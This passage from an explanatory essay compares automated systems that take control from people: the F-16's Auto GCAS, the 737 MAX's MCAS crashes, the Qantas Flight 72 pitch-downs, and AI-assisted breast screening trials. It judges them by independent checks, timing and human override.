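The US Air Force took the opposite approach and made its system wait as long as possible before taking over. Fighter pilots can fly a working aircraft into the ground when they become disoriented, fixate on a target, or black out in a tight turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It takes over when the predicted path barely clears the ground.

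Fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground deliberately, so a system that intervened early would constantly interfere. At 450 knots, a 20-second warning like those in airliners would come more than 4.6 kilometres before impact, when a pilot on an attack run is usually in full control. The developers therefore counted an activation as a nuisance if it came before an alert pilot would have pulled up. Air Combat Command lists, among other design requirements, that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions".

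In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, Inagaki (2005) rates the version that first tells the pilot to pull up as level 4 on the scale of automation, rising to level 6 if the pilot does not respond. According to Defence Blog, the fielded system requires no action from the pilot, who may be unconscious, but it has an override.

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In the first save, according to Air Force Magazine, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second". Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, reports the fourth confirmed save. That pilot was unconscious, so the chance of a response to a warning, which strongly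 affects the comparison between warning and braking, was zero.

The counts come from the system's developers, but are more convincing than a similar count for cars would be. Auto GCAS acts when almost no time remains for a successful recovery, so a pilot who has not started to pull up by then would very probably have crashed. Waiting until that point therefore makes the takeover easier to evaluate as well as less annoying.

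The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from such crashes is weaker, because it is an estimate of what the system can do, not a measured fall in the death rate. The public tallies also leave out how often the system activates needlessly. Waiting to take over is also risky, because if the map is wrong or the aircraft turns more slowly than the computer predicts, there may be no height left to correct the error.

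### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show what happens when a system keeps acting on a false measurement. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time to estimate the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

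Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 and killed all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 report, traced the accident through several steps:

1. A repair shop in Florida miscalibrated an angle-of-attack sensor by 21 degrees.
2. Engineers in Bali fitted it to the left side of the aircraft the day before the crash. The investigators found no reliable record of a successful installation test.
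3. On the accident flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. It set off a stall warning on the captain's side, along with alerts about speed and altitude.
4. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.
5. The captain raised the nose again with the trim switches on the control wheel. This stopped MCAS, but five seconds after each correction it could start again.
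6. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to keep up.

The pilots could have stopped MCAS for the rest of the flight with two cutout switches. The crew of the previous flight, which had the same fault, did so with the help of a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, and landed safely. But their written report did not mention the stall warning or the switches. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the next crew had to work out what was happening from its effects while dealing with several alerts that seemed unrelated.

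The investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Boeing had judged a single sensor acceptable because it expected pilots to recognise and correct an unwanted movement within seconds. This in effect made the pilots the second check on the sensor without anyone telling them.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. Soon after takeoff, the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. The crew knew about MCAS from warnings issued after the first crash, and they used the cutout switches. The switches also turned off the electric trim, and the crew could not turn the backup wheel by hand because the engines were still at takeoff power and the aircraft was flying too fast. They apparently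 switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

In its 2022 final report, Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau blamed the crash on repeated MCAS commands caused by the faulty sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was central, but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had said too little about the crew, including their failure to reduce thrust. It also thought an object such as a bird had probably struck the sensor, whereas the Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault. Both accounts can be right about the crew, because a procedure is a fragile safeguard if it works only when pilots also control their speed while handling many alerts.

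In both accidents, there was evidence throughout that MCAS might be wrong. The other sensor disagreed with the first by a wide margin, and the pilots kept undoing what the software did. Twenty corrections in a row are strong evidence that either the crew or the software has misread the situation, but the software made no use of them. Inagaki describes a similar conflict between pilot and automation at Nagoya in 1994. The pilot of an Airbus A300 had accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing, then pushed the nose down to land anyway. The autopilot treated that force as a disturbance and moved the tail further to raise the nose, until the aircraft stalled and crashed.

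Before the MAX returned to service, the US Federal Aviation Administration required changes that address each weakness. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

### Qantas Flight 72

Comparing sensors is safer than relying on one, but the comparison can fail too. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down, and again less than three minutes later. The first dive threw people against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously.

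The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explained the cause in its 2011 report. The A330 has three units that supply data such as speed and angle of attack to its flight control computers. One began sending brief false spikes marked as valid. The computers could reject an isolated spike. If the first or second angle-of-attack value differed too much from the median of all three, they ignored the new data and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present just as those 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as real.

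The computers then calculated that the aircraft was close to stalling, although it was flying level, and two protective functions together commanded 10 degrees of nose-down elevator. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond at first because the protection overrode the pilot. Once the false command ended, the captain regained control and climbed back. The crew could not identify the cause or rule out a recurrence, so they diverted to Learmonth, an airfield in Western Australia.

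The investigators found no other case of this in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. Three sensors and a filter had made the failure extremely rare but not impossible. Airbus rewrote the filter. The case also shows why a unit's report of its own health is weak evidence. The faulty unit sent bad data and labelled them valid for the same reason, and any self-estimate is circular in this way.

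### Breast screening

Researchers can test takeovers in screening through trials, because a takeover can wait for hours and a person can check the result. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, so the software took over the second reading for most women. The radiologists saw the scores and, for higher-risk images, the software's marks on suspicious areas, and they decided whom to call back for more tests.

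The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues published the detection results in 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings, in 2026.

| Result | With the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
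| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With the program, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. Interval cancers matter most for safety because they include tumours that the readers missed. Their rate was 12% lower with the program, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's requirement that the rate be at most 20% higher, but it does not establish an improvement.

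The program's group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be tumours that the next screening would have found, in which case earlier treatment may help. Others may be slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. Later screening rounds will show how many there are of each.

Germany's PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where radiologists chose whether to read each case with a program's help. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women when they used it. The researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups but could not rule out that the radiologists' choices affected the result.

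The program labelled 57% of mammograms as normal, though two radiologists still read every one. Its "safety net" raised an alert if a radiologist was about to clear a mammogram that the program had rated highly suspicious. The alert is a weak intervention and comes after the radiologist has formed an opinion, so the radiologist's initial judgment is largely independent.

The safety net raised 3,959 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. If the program had been able to recall women without a radiologist's agreement, it might have recalled up to 3,418 more, adding 13 recalls per 1,000 women screened to the actual 37. The radiologists' refusals prevented this large increase, though some of the women not recalled may have had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the program had labelled normal, which it would have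 missed if it had taken over those cases.

CoDoC goes further towards a full takeover, but only in tests on past data. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) built it on the deferral rule. It uses earlier cases with known outcomes to learn the scores at which a diagnostic program is more reliable than clinicians. On British mammograms, it would have reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' work by 66%.

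Those clinicians had read ordinary lists of mostly normal mammograms. If a rule sent them only the doubtful third, they would see cancer more often and might become quicker to suspect it, or tire sooner. Replaying old decisions cannot show how their reading would change, so CoDoC's figures justify running a trial like MASAI but cannot replace it.

### Four features compared

Four features help explain these records: whether the system has an independent check on its inputs, how narrow its task is, how late it acts, and whether a person can override it.

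| System | Independent check | Task | Timing | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Varies by model | Braking | Late, but too early in some recalled cars | Yes, with little time to use it |
| Auto GCAS | Map and navigation data, with little time for the pilot to check | One escape manoeuvre | As late as possible | Yes |
| Original MCAS | None in the software | Tilting the tail | Whenever one sensor read high, repeatedly | Temporary, unless the crew used the cutout switches |
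| A330 protection | Three sensors, with a gap in the filter | Lowering the nose | Near a stall, by design | Not while active |
| MASAI | A radiologist who sees the program's score | Second reading | Before anyone reads the image | Radiologists decide on recall |
| PRAIM safety net | A radiologist who judges first | An alert | After the radiologist's judgment | Yes |

MCAS was dangerous on the 737 MAX despite its narrow task. It moved a single control surface for a single purpose, which seems as narrow as automatic braking, but it could repeat its action without limit, so small movements added up to a dive. It is better to measure narrowness by how much harm a system can do before someone corrects it. By that measure, a screening program that removes one of two readers has a narrower task than software that can keep moving an airliner's tail.

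Taking over late reduces needless takeovers only if the system's measurements are right. Boeing and Airbus both intended their protections to wait, as Auto GCAS does, and act only when the aircraft was near a stall. False readings made the protections act in normal flight.

How much an override helps depends on how well the person can diagnose the problem and correct it. The Lion Air crew had an override but did not know which switches would end the fault. The Ethiopian crew used the right switches but then could not move the tail by hand. A radiologist who rejects an alert, by contrast, has the image, the time and a colleague to consult.

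An independent check is therefore the most useful safeguard, because the others rely on it. Its benefit depends on what the system does when the check disagrees. The MAX had a second sensor that its software did not read, and the A330 read three but could still accept a bad value. The revised MCAS stops when its sensors conflict and does not keep repeating an action that the pilots have undone. It still doesn't estimate whether the pilots trust it, but the aircraft's safety no longer depends on it overriding them.
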